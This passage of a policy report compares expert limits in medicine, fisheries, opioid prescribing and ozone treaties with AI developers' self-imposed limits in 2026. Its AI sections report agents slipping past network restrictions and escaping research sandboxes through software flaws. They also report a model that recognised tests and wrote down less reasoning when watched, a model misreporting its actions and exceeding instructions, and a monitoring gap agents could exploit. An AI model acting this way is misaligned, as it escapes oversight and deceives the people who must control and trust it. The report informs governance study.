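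However, technique cannot explain the whole American delay. Swedish clinics managed with the methods of 2003, when freezing was much less reliable. Sweden also pays for many patients' treatment, while American women paid $10,000 to $15,000 per cycle in 2009, according to CTV News' *Octo mom spawns bills limiting embryo implants*. ASRM reports that insurance cover is associated with fewer embryos per transfer and far fewer births of triplets or more. *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance* shows that, although the same guideline applied across American states and territories in 2014, the share of women under 35 who chose to have a single embryo transferred ranged from 4.3 to 67.9 per cent.

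Finland and Japan help to separate the effect of law from that of funding. Finnish clinics moved to transferring one embryo at a time without a law, but patients received public subsidies. In Japan, most patients paid for their own treatment, and the professional society recommended single-embryo transfer in 2008. By 2012, 82.6 per cent of Japanese transfers used one embryo, according to *Pregnant after assisted reproduction*, which attributes this to clinics accepting that a healthy baby matters more than a high success rate. Neither a law nor generous funding is therefore strictly necessary if the profession is convinced. Sweden's rule probably brought forward a change that would have come anyway, but the size of its effect remains uncertain because countries were not randomly assigned different rules.

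### The Suleman case

In July 2008, a Beverly Hills doctor, Michael Kamrava, transferred 12 embryos to Nadya Suleman, who was 33 and already had six children through IVF. The ASRM guideline allowed no more than two at her age. She gave birth to octuplets on 26 January 2009.

ASRM expelled Kamrava that year, but it had no authority over his licence, as Progress Educational Trust's *Octomum doctor could still be struck off* explains. The Medical Board of California, which had that authority, rejected an administrative judge's recommendation of five years of probation and revoked the licence from July 2011, almost three years after the transfer. Los Angeles Times' *California medical board revokes license of ‘Octomom’ doctor* reports that the decision was also influenced by the cases of two other patients, one of them a 48-year-old who became pregnant with quadruplets after Kamrava transferred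 seven embryos.

The guideline had no legal force, but it helped the board show how far Kamrava had strayed from normal practice. The board said he should have transferred no more than two embryos, according to CBS News' *Octomom Nadya Suleman's doctor loses medical license*. However, revoking licences is a crude way to enforce a numerical limit. California had 122,000 practising doctors and had revoked nine licences for gross negligence in the previous financial year. A doctor who transferred three embryos instead of two was unlikely to lose a licence, and such breaches were common. CTV News cites government reports in which only 83 of 426 clinics followed the guideline for women under 35.

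Legislators in several states responded with bills. In Georgia, Senator Ralph Hudgens proposed capping transfers at two embryos for women under 40 and three for older women. *Bills seek to regulate in vitro fertilization* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports that ASRM's president complained the bill would replace doctors' judgement with politicians'. An anti-abortion group had asked Hudgens to sponsor the bill. The version that the state Senate passed, the *Ethical Treatment of Human Embryos Act* (2009), no longer limited transfers, and it died in the House.

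The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 810* instead used a single sentence to prohibit doctors from implanting more embryos than ASRM's "current recommendations" allowed. ASRM's president said the idea made "a great deal of sense" and urged other states to copy it. The profession did not object to a legally binding limit as long as it controlled the number and doctors could still make exceptions. Missouri's limit would also have tightened automatically as ASRM revised its guideline, whereas Georgia's limit of two embryos for a woman of 30 would look lax today.

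### Trainee doctors' hours

Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, died in a New York hospital in March 1984, hours after trainee doctors admitted her. Her father blamed their long shifts and poor supervision. New York responded in 1989 by legally limiting trainees to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and 24 hours at a stretch.

For about a decade, many hospitals ignored the limit. State inspectors made surprise visits to 12 hospitals in 1998 and found that more than a third of trainees were working over 85 hours a week. In New York City, about three-quarters of surgical trainees were working over 95 hours. The state then raised the fines and paid a contractor to inspect every teaching hospital each year. The contractor's first round still found violations at about two-thirds of the hospitals it visited. Compliance improved as the annual inspections continued, although the limit and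 its legal status had not changed since 1989.

The rest of the country got its limit from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), a private body that approves training programmes. In 2001, campaigners petitioned OSHA to regulate trainees' hours, and members of Congress introduced a bill to do so. The prospect of a law helped lead ACGME to adopt its own 80-hour limit, which took effect in July 2003. ACGME's plans then made a law seem unnecessary, and OSHA cited them when it rejected the petition.

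ACGME's limit is not law, but a hospital needs accreditation to attract trainees and receive federal money for training them. Within weeks of the limit taking effect, ACGME moved to withdraw accreditation from the internal medicine programme at Johns Hopkins, one of America's most prestigious hospitals, for breaking the hours rules. The hospital changed its schedules and got its accreditation back.

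Ordinary breaches were harder to detect. In a 2006 study by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, 84 per cent of 1,278 first-year doctors surveyed reported at least one month in which their hours broke the new limits. ACGME's own figures showed far fewer violations. Trainees had good reason not to complain to the accreditor, since they could lose their route to qualification if their programme closed. Monitoring was also expensive. *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards* describes hospitals buying electronic systems and hiring staff to track hours, and raises the concern that counting hours encouraged a "clock punching" mentality.

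In 2011, the ACGME went further and capped first-year doctors' shifts at 16 hours. The scientific argument for the cap was plausible. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites an analysis of 60 studies in which less than 30 hours without sleep reduced trainee doctors' performance by 1.5 standard deviations on a wide range of tests. But shorter shifts mean doctors hand patients over more often, and information can get lost.

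Two large trials tested which effect mattered more by randomly assigning whole training programmes to either the 2011 rules or flexible rules with no limit on shift length. Both groups kept the 80-hour weekly limit.

| | FIRST | iCOMPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Field | general surgery | internal medicine |
| Size | 117 programmes | 63 programmes |
| Trial year | 2014–15 | 2015–16 |
| Patient outcome | death or serious complication within 30 days of surgery | death within 30 days of admission |
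| Flexible shifts | 9.1% | 12.5%, from 12.6% the year before |
| Standard limits | 9.0% | 12.2%, from 12.7% the year before |

In FIRST, surgeons on flexible schedules were about half as likely to report leaving during an operation because of the rules, but more likely to say that work harmed their personal lives. In iCOMPARE, first-year doctors with flexible shifts were less satisfied with their education and well-being. iCOMPARE defined in advance any excess in mortality below one percentage point as acceptable, which is a generous margin because it would allow almost one extra death per 100 patients.

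The randomised trials contradict much of the earlier evidence. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* pooled 25 studies, most of them not randomised, and found that the odds of death were about 11 per cent lower with shorter shifts. The two randomised trials in the review found no significant effect (relative risk 1.02). When the reviewers excluded studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit outside surgery disappeared, which suggests that the apparent benefit in those studies came from improvements hospitals were making anyway. As with embryo transfer, a before-and-after comparison can make a limit look more effective than it was.

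ACGME dropped the 16-hour cap in 2017, six years after introducing it, and let first-year doctors work 24 hours again, with up to four more for handing over patients. It relied partly on FIRST, but not on iCOMPARE's mortality results, which came out two years later. Six years is slow by the standards of AI, but few regulators have suspended their own rule for randomly chosen organisations to test it. New York's programmes could not join FIRST because the state's legal limit still applied to them.

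Europe chose a stricter legal limit. The EU's Working Time Directive limits work to an average of 48 hours a week, and countries had to apply this limit fully to trainee doctors by 2009, with some extensions. Compliance has been uneven. Ireland's junior doctors went on strike in October 2013 over shifts longer than 24 hours. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Greece had failed to apply the limit to its hospital doctors. The court rejected a similar case against Ireland because the European Commission had not proved its claims. Countries may also let individual doctors opt out, so many hospitals legally exceed 48 hours.

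### Nurse staffing

California is the main American test of legal ratios in hospitals. Since 2004 it has limited the number of patients per nurse, and *Citation Network Analysis of Nurse Staffing Research from the Past Two Decades* gives the current limits as five on general medical and surgical wards and two in critical care. The hospital industry objected that nobody had enough data to set a safe minimum, according to *Nurses' Working Conditions*. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* reports that twelve other states later passed weaker laws, which require hospitals to set up staffing committees, disclose their staffing levels, or both.

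Xinxin Han, Patricia Pittman and Burt Barnow compared staffing ratios, committees and public reporting in a 2021 study of American hospitals. They found that California's ratios added about one hour of registered nurses' time per patient per day, but found little sign that committees or public reporting had raised staffing. A before-and-after study of California alone would have exaggerated the effect, because registered nurses' hours on general wards rose by 22.9 per cent across the country between 2004 and 2011.

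Whether patients benefited is less clear. For a 2010 study, Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed 22,336 nurses and found that those on California's medical and surgical wards cared for about two fewer patients each than nurses in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They estimated that with California's ratios, New Jersey would have had 13.9 per cent fewer deaths among surgical patients and Pennsylvania 10.6 per cent fewer. But the study compared hospitals at one time, and better-staffed hospitals may differ in other ways. Andrew Cook and colleagues followed California's hospitals over time for a 2012 study. Staffing rose where it had been low, but they found no improvement in the two patient outcomes they measured. *The association between higher nurse staffing standards in the fee schedules* also calls the evidence on California's patients mixed.

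*Relationship Between the Nurse–Patient Ratio and Adverse Events in Conventional Hospitalization Units* attributes a 9 per cent reduction in deaths to the more flexible system in Queensland, Australia. Queensland's ratios are also mandatory, so this result supports flexibility within a legal limit, not replacing the limit with guidance. England, by contrast, relies on guidance. *A Delphi-based framework for optimizing nurse staffing in Chinese hospitals* notes that English hospitals face no direct legal or financial penalty for ignoring the national staffing guidelines.

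Japan again used a financial incentive in 2006, when it began paying hospitals more for wards with one nurse for every seven patients. Hospitals could keep the old ratio and accept the lower fee, but the higher payment increased the number of nurses.

### What made guidance work, and what AI has

Medical guidance worked best when the organisation behind it could withhold something its members needed. ACGME can close a training programme, but ASRM and SART can only expel a member, and an expelled clinic can keep operating unless the law makes membership matter. Tennessee requires SART membership, according to ASRM. AI developers don't need a professional body's approval, and a bad report from the auditors they hire under the White House accord would not stop them from training a model.

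Payers often have more influence than professional bodies, because they can refuse a single treatment without ending anyone's career. US Fertility's *Implementation of a Medical Advisory Board (MAB) Review Policy* (2024) describes an American fertility-benefits company that requires doctors to get approval before they transfer more than one embryo. The company reports far fewer multiple-embryo transfers and multiple pregnancies as a result. Governments and large companies could refuse to buy AI from developers that exceed an expert limit. An insurer could make the limit a condition of cover, but none of the accord's four layers of control concerns insurance.

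Publishing results can either weaken or strengthen compliance with voluntary limits. A 1992 law made American fertility clinics report their success rates, and for years this rewarded doctors who transferred too many embryos. Patients can now also look up how often a clinic's patients have twins or triplets. AI developers are closer to the clinics' earlier position. They compete on published capability scores, while the safety information that state laws require has no common scale that would let customers compare companies.

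AI developers do face the threat of legislation, which helped produce ACGME's limit, but the threat is weaker while the federal government prefers self-policing. Inspection is even weaker, because governments still rely on developers to report their own compute. New York needed yearly visits to hospitals to enforce a simple limit on hours.

The medical examples may also make guidance look more promising than it would be for AI. American clinics accepted the one-embryo limit after better freezing had made it easy to obey, since a patient whose first transfer failed could return to have another frozen embryo transferred. An AI developer that stops at a shared limit may lose its lead to a company that does not, and nothing comparable to freezing has yet reduced that risk.

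## How AI developers have kept the limits they set themselves

No outside body can shut down an AI developer, but OpenAI and Anthropic both held back their own models several times in 2026. They paused training, cancelled a release and delayed the start of a new model, mostly after AI agents hacked into other organisations' systems over the summer. Both companies had earlier loosened written promises to stop at particular levels of danger. They have been more willing to stop when they judged it necessary than to commit to stopping in advance.

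### Promises to stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the company's earlier limit of medium risk with two thresholds, High and Critical. It applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

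The new version also contains an escape clause of the kind Karnofsky expected early commitments to need. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

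Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one, and that safety experts disagreed about the revision. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarizes the clause as meaning that OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does. That summary leaves out the clause's conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

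In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as a sharper focus on the most serious risks. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi was not convinced and pointed out that the first version had set a Critical threshold for a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

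Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Unlike the old promise, which set a written condition, this one depends on what the company's leaders believe. Thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would learn that this belief was wrong.

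In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its framework to include a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's promise to halt became relevant on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. One way a model can reach the Critical threshold is by using suitable tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

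OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Some Astra training continued under stricter security rules, while many other jobs waited until engineers could move them to safer systems.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that monitoring a model's use takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the use itself.

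By late September, OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it had never confirmed that Astra reached Critical, and the framework required a halt only until the company had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI judged both questions itself, and the testers had no veto. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

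OpenAI is also rewriting the framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes announced in August mostly added safeguards, but a company that can rewrite a limit as its models reach it could also weaken that limit.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed the company's internet restrictions during training. Its task was to find information about a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent looked for other routes, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI had argued that the run was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach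 the live internet.

The company stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had searched for other gaps.

The length of the pause is unclear. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which would have begun on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the single run. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

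OpenAI set the conditions for resuming frontier AI training and decided when it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company described the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

Outsiders can check at least one result of the pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the Brotli project has since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. The harm to OpenAI from pausing is harder to check, and the main evidence for it is Altman and Brockman's statement that the pause hurt the company's competitive position.

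On 28 September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. None of the framework's High or Critical thresholds covers a model that misreports its actions to users, so OpenAI was stricter than its written limits required.

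In thezvi's view, OpenAI's decision to cancel the release left Anthropic with a clear lead among the most capable models. But Altman called it a normal business decision, saying the model would not have been good for users. The decision served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the two conflicted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites both the training pauses and the cancelled release as evidence that the company is pacing itself.

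### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had also stopped some work before its November announcement. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after disclosing three incidents in July, the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, he thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

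Anthropic's latest delay moves the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as wanting to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to security and alignment work and to build computing systems that better protect the model's parameters from theft.

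Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Satellite images cannot show when it begins either. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, observes that a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

Securities law provides a partial check on developers' claims. Anthropic told investors in a filing on 26 October, before its shares began trading, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something.

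Amodei calls the delays costly, and the filing warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow Anthropic relative to its competitors. Investors did not seem alarmed, as the shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run may slow AI very little. In the AI Futures Project analysis that also modelled the proposed legal waiting period, Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Much of the gap probably arises because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work can continue during the delay. The estimate does not include any benefit to Anthropic from better security.

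The 14-day rule also has a modest effect. By the earlier waiting-period formula, it would delay each new generation by about five days if the latest model made research 1.5 times as fast, and by about nine days if it tripled the speed. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. An evaluator who could see how employees use the model could check those decisions, but the public could not.

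Anthropic's hold on general release is easier to observe, because anyone can see whether a new model is available. But it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the hold, so it has probably lost few sales so far. The hold will end when Anthropic decides its filters against misuse have improved enough.

### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outsiders check more of their work. Anthropic already published reports of hundreds of pages on its models, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He therefore committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why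 AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. But the companies have kept this promise only in part, because evaluators still see less than employees do. Evaluators cannot confirm that a company delayed a training plan unless they can see the plan.

Wider access can help outside reviewers find weaknesses in a developer's monitoring. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, test its internal monitoring. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

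OpenAI deserves some credit for letting in reviewers who were likely to embarrass it. Their findings also show why OpenAI's own assurances are not enough, since it relies on monitoring to catch agents that escape its other controls.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body early in 2027, according to thezvi. It could define "employee-like access", which each company now defines for itself.

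### Broken promises and revised ones

OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each published a revised framework and gave its reasons. Critics can fairly call the promises weak or temporary, but neither company was secretly breaking a rule it still claimed to follow.

Other revisions were harder to notice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized one of them in 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level before it trained models that needed the third, but a later version of its commitments dropped this promise. Anthropic's public summary of changes did not highlight the removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

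Anthropic has also failed to apply safeguards where it should have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to models, including the powerful Mythos Preview. This access remained possible for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from a tip from outside the company.

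At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments. In 2025, Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on its flagship model, and the first version had little detail, according to Obsolete. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had called the model's first release experimental, so whether a company has kept such a promise can depend on what counts as a release.

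In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to grade 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Some of them may have had good security that they kept secret, so a low score may reflect a lack of public evidence rather than a broken promise.

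Developers can limit their exposure to the state laws' penalties for broken promises by putting their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements and kept practices that go beyond those requirements in its separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy, according to thezvi. If regulators enforce only the legal documents, a company could break a stricter promise in its voluntary framework without risking these penalties.

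## What happens when the law takes over experts' numbers

A legislature can close the gap between developers' voluntary promises and their legal duties by making an expert body's number binding on everyone, but the results depend heavily on how the law is written. American fishing law binds fishery managers to their scientists' latest advice. Many states turned the figures in a medical guideline into fixed limits on opioid prescriptions. The ozone treaty lets governments tighten its limits as the science changes.

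### From a fish count to a catch limit

Each fishing crew gains by catching more now, even if the whole fleet loses later because too few fish remain to breed. In US federal waters, the Magnuson–Stevens Act restrains this competition. Eight regional councils, on which the fishing industry is well represented, recommend catch limits to the federal agency NOAA Fisheries. Since Congress revised the act in 2006, a council may not set a limit above the level its own scientific committee recommends.

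The calculation starts from the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that a stock can support over the long term. In a simple model, a stock weighing N tonnes in a habitat that can hold K tonnes grows each year by:

growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Growth is fastest when the stock is at half of K. With r = 0.4 and K = 100,000 tonnes, a stock of 50,000 tonnes grows by 10,000 tonnes a year, and crews can catch that amount every year without shrinking the stock.

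NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* describes the steps for turning this yield into a catch limit. The table applies these steps to summer flounder, an Atlantic flatfish, using the 2026 figures in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

| Step | What it does | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit | estimates the catch that matches the maximum sustainable yield | 14,466 |
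| Acceptable biological catch | subtracts a margin for scientific uncertainty | 13,611 |
| Commercial catch limit | gives commercial boats their share; anglers get the other 6,125 tonnes | 7,486 |
| Commercial catch target | subtracts 12 per cent for management uncertainty | 6,585 |
| Commercial quota | subtracts 790 tonnes of fish that crews throw back dead | 5,795 |

The two margins cover different errors. Scientists may overestimate the stock, so their committee took about 6 per cent off the overfishing limit. Managers may also fail to keep the catch within the limit, for instance because catch reports are late or too low, so they took off another 12 per cent.

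A ceiling of this kind can rise as well as fall. The commercial quota for summer flounder, for example, was 45 per cent higher than in 2025. The law binds the council to the scientific committee's advice but does not hold the committee to one formula. For black sea bass, the committee distrusted the latest projections and supported another method, which gave a 31 per cent increase.

### Results in American waters

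NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* reports that 23 of the 372 fish stocks whose status was known, or 6 per cent, were subject to overfishing at the end of 2024. The agency did not know whether another 150 stocks were. Catches stayed within the annual limit for about 91 per cent of stocks, and 51 stocks had recovered to their target size since 2000. *By the Numbers*, from the American environmental group NRDC, adds that the number of stocks subject to overfishing has fallen little in a decade, and names summer flounder among those that returned to the overfishing list.

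The best evidence that the law caused recoveries concerns an earlier provision. Since 1996, managers have had to rebuild any fish stock that falls below a scientific threshold, normally within ten years. The threshold is often half the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. *Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus, 2025) compared American stocks that fell below the threshold with European stocks that fell below a similar one between 1996 and 2016, when Europe was only beginning to adopt such a duty. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. Six to ten years afterwards, the American stocks were 52 per cent larger relative to the European ones.

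Frank and Oremus looked for other explanations and found no sign that better growing conditions or falling demand had caused the recoveries. They found that some boats moved to healthier stocks nearby and that the United States imported more seafood, so part of the fishing pressure may have shifted elsewhere. For at least 69 per cent of rebuilt stocks, fishing revenue over the whole period was worth more than they estimate it would have been without the law. That calculation leaves out stocks that never recovered, which makes the policy look more profitable than it was.

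Enforcement mattered too. In New England, crews often exceeded their limits. When Frank and Oremus left that region out, the share of fish that American crews caught fell by about 12 per cent relative to Europe. With New England included, they could not detect a difference between the United States and Europe.

The system also needs regular scientific assessments. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) criticized delays, staff cuts, and the absence of a status report that the law requires and NOAA normally publishes each spring. If assessments stop, councils must keep following advice that no longer reflects the state of fish stocks.

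### European ministers and their scientists

In the European Union, scientists advise on catch limits, the European Commission proposes them, and national ministers decide. Ministers may exceed the advice, and for years they usually did. Carpenter's *Landing the blame* found that they set limits 20 per cent above the advice on average between 2001 and 2015. A report of the same name by the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, followed the practice to 2019. It found that the average excess fell from 39 to 10 per cent, and the share of limits above the advice from eight in ten to five in ten.

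In the model above, if ministers exceed the advice by 20 per cent every year and scientists lower their advice as the stock shrinks, the stock settles at 40,000 tonnes instead of 50,000. The yearly catch settles at 9,600 tonnes instead of 10,000. If ministers instead set the limit at 12,000 tonnes and never revise it, the stock disappears in the fourteenth year.

Ministers sometimes have a good reason to exceed the advice. Nets catch several species at once, and a catch limit of zero for a depleted species could close a healthy fishery for another. Ministers therefore allow small accidental catches even where scientists recommend none, as Baird Maritime's *EU approves 2026 fishing opportunities agreement with UK* explains.

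European fishing has nonetheless become much more sustainable. A 2013 reform required fishing at sustainable rates by 2020 but let ministers keep setting the yearly limits. According to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026), about 67 per cent of fully assessed stocks in the North-East Atlantic were fished too hard from 2003 to 2008, compared with 20 per cent in 2023 and 31 per cent in 2024. The total weight of fish rose by about 37 per cent between 2003 and 2022. The European Commission (2025) reported that ministers followed the advice in 81 per cent of the 2026 limits for the Atlantic and the waters between Denmark and Sweden.

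Ministers can therefore reduce overfishing without a legal ceiling set by scientists, though Europe acted later than the United States and still has more overfishing. The size of the gap is uncertain because the American figure covers hundreds of stocks, while the Commission's trend for the North-East Atlantic covers 60. Environmental conditions also differ between regions. In the Baltic, where stocks have not recovered significantly, poor conditions have made fish less able to withstand fishing. Europe shares other stocks with countries whose fishing it cannot control. In 2025, most members of the regional fisheries commission opposed an EU proposal to follow scientific advice on mackerel, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025).

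Some researchers want Europe to take decisions on fishing quotas away from ministers. *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), from the German ocean research centre GEOMAR, summarises a paper by Rainer Froese and colleagues that proposes setting quotas independently of national interests. But they also argue that scientists systematically overestimate the size of European fish stocks. If they are right, a ceiling based on today's assessments would permit overfishing even if every minister obeyed it. The Thünen Institute, a German federal research body, notes that their case rests on several selected examples.

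### The opioid guideline

American doctors prescribed opioid painkillers far more freely from the 1990s onwards, and many more people died of overdoses. In March 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, published a voluntary guideline. *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) is for primary care doctors treating adults with chronic pain, and does not cover active cancer treatment.

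The guideline compared drugs by converting each daily dose into morphine milligram equivalents (MME). Oxycodone is about 1.5 times as strong as morphine, so a patient who takes 60 milligrams a day receives:

60 × 1.5 = 90 MME

Doctors were to weigh benefits and risks carefully before raising a dose to 50 MME a day, and to avoid raising it to 90 unless they could justify the decision. For sudden pain, such as pain from an injury, three days' supply would often be enough and more than seven would rarely be needed. "Often" and "rarely" left room for judgement. The dose figures applied to increases, not to patients who had already taken high doses for years.

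Many institutions removed that room for judgment. By late 2018, more than 30 states had passed laws limiting how much doctors could prescribe, and many of these capped a first opioid prescription for acute pain at seven days or fewer. Not every state copied the CDC, since the governor of Massachusetts signed a seven-day limit the day before the guideline appeared. Walmart's pharmacies limited such prescriptions to seven days and 50 MME a day. *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2019) reports that by 2018 most state Medicaid agencies, which insure people on low incomes, had applied the guideline in at least part of their programmes.

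There was a case for hard limits on opioid prescriptions, because doctors had overprescribed for two decades while free to use their own judgement, and a pharmacist can check a seven-day limit at the counter.

Opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012 and fell faster after 2016. Amy Bohnert and colleagues calculated in 2018 that prescriptions of at least 90 MME a day fell by 3.56 per 100,000 people each month before the guideline and by 8.00 afterwards. State laws seem to have added little. In a 2022 study of adults with commercial insurance, Emma McGinty and colleagues found that the laws produced only small, statistically insignificant changes in prescribing.

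Some patients suffered when doctors cut their opioid doses. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 people who had taken stable, fairly high doses for at least a year. There were 9.3 overdoses and withdrawal crises per 100 patients a year after a dose reduction, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses had not fallen. The rates for mental health crises were 7.6 and 3.3. Doctors may have been more likely to cut the doses of patients already in trouble, so the reductions may not have caused the whole difference. The study also began in 2008, and many of the reductions had nothing to do with the guideline or the laws.

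It is equally hard to say how many lives lower prescribing saved. Opioid deaths kept rising after 2016, mainly because illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger drug, had spread through the street supply.

In April 2019, the guideline's three authors publicly objected to "hard limits and abrupt tapering of drug dosages", as quoted in O'Reilly's *How the CDC's opioid prescribing guidance went astray*. Medical Economics reported that the CDC also warned that doctors had cut off people in active cancer treatment, acute sickle cell crises or pain after surgery, none of whom the guideline covered.

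In November 2022, the CDC replaced the guideline with the *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022). The new recommendations contain no dose or duration limits. Figures appear only in the supporting text, and the CDC warned against using the guideline as an inflexible standard. But the agency could not amend a state statute or an insurer's contract, so limits based on the old figures stayed in force until each institution changed them.

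### Tightening the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The 1987 *Montreal Protocol* (EUR-Lex) required countries to cut CFC production and consumption to half of 1986 levels, but scientists soon concluded that this was not enough.

Changing a treaty usually requires each government to ratify the new text, which can take years. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* provides a shorter route, called an adjustment:

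1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.
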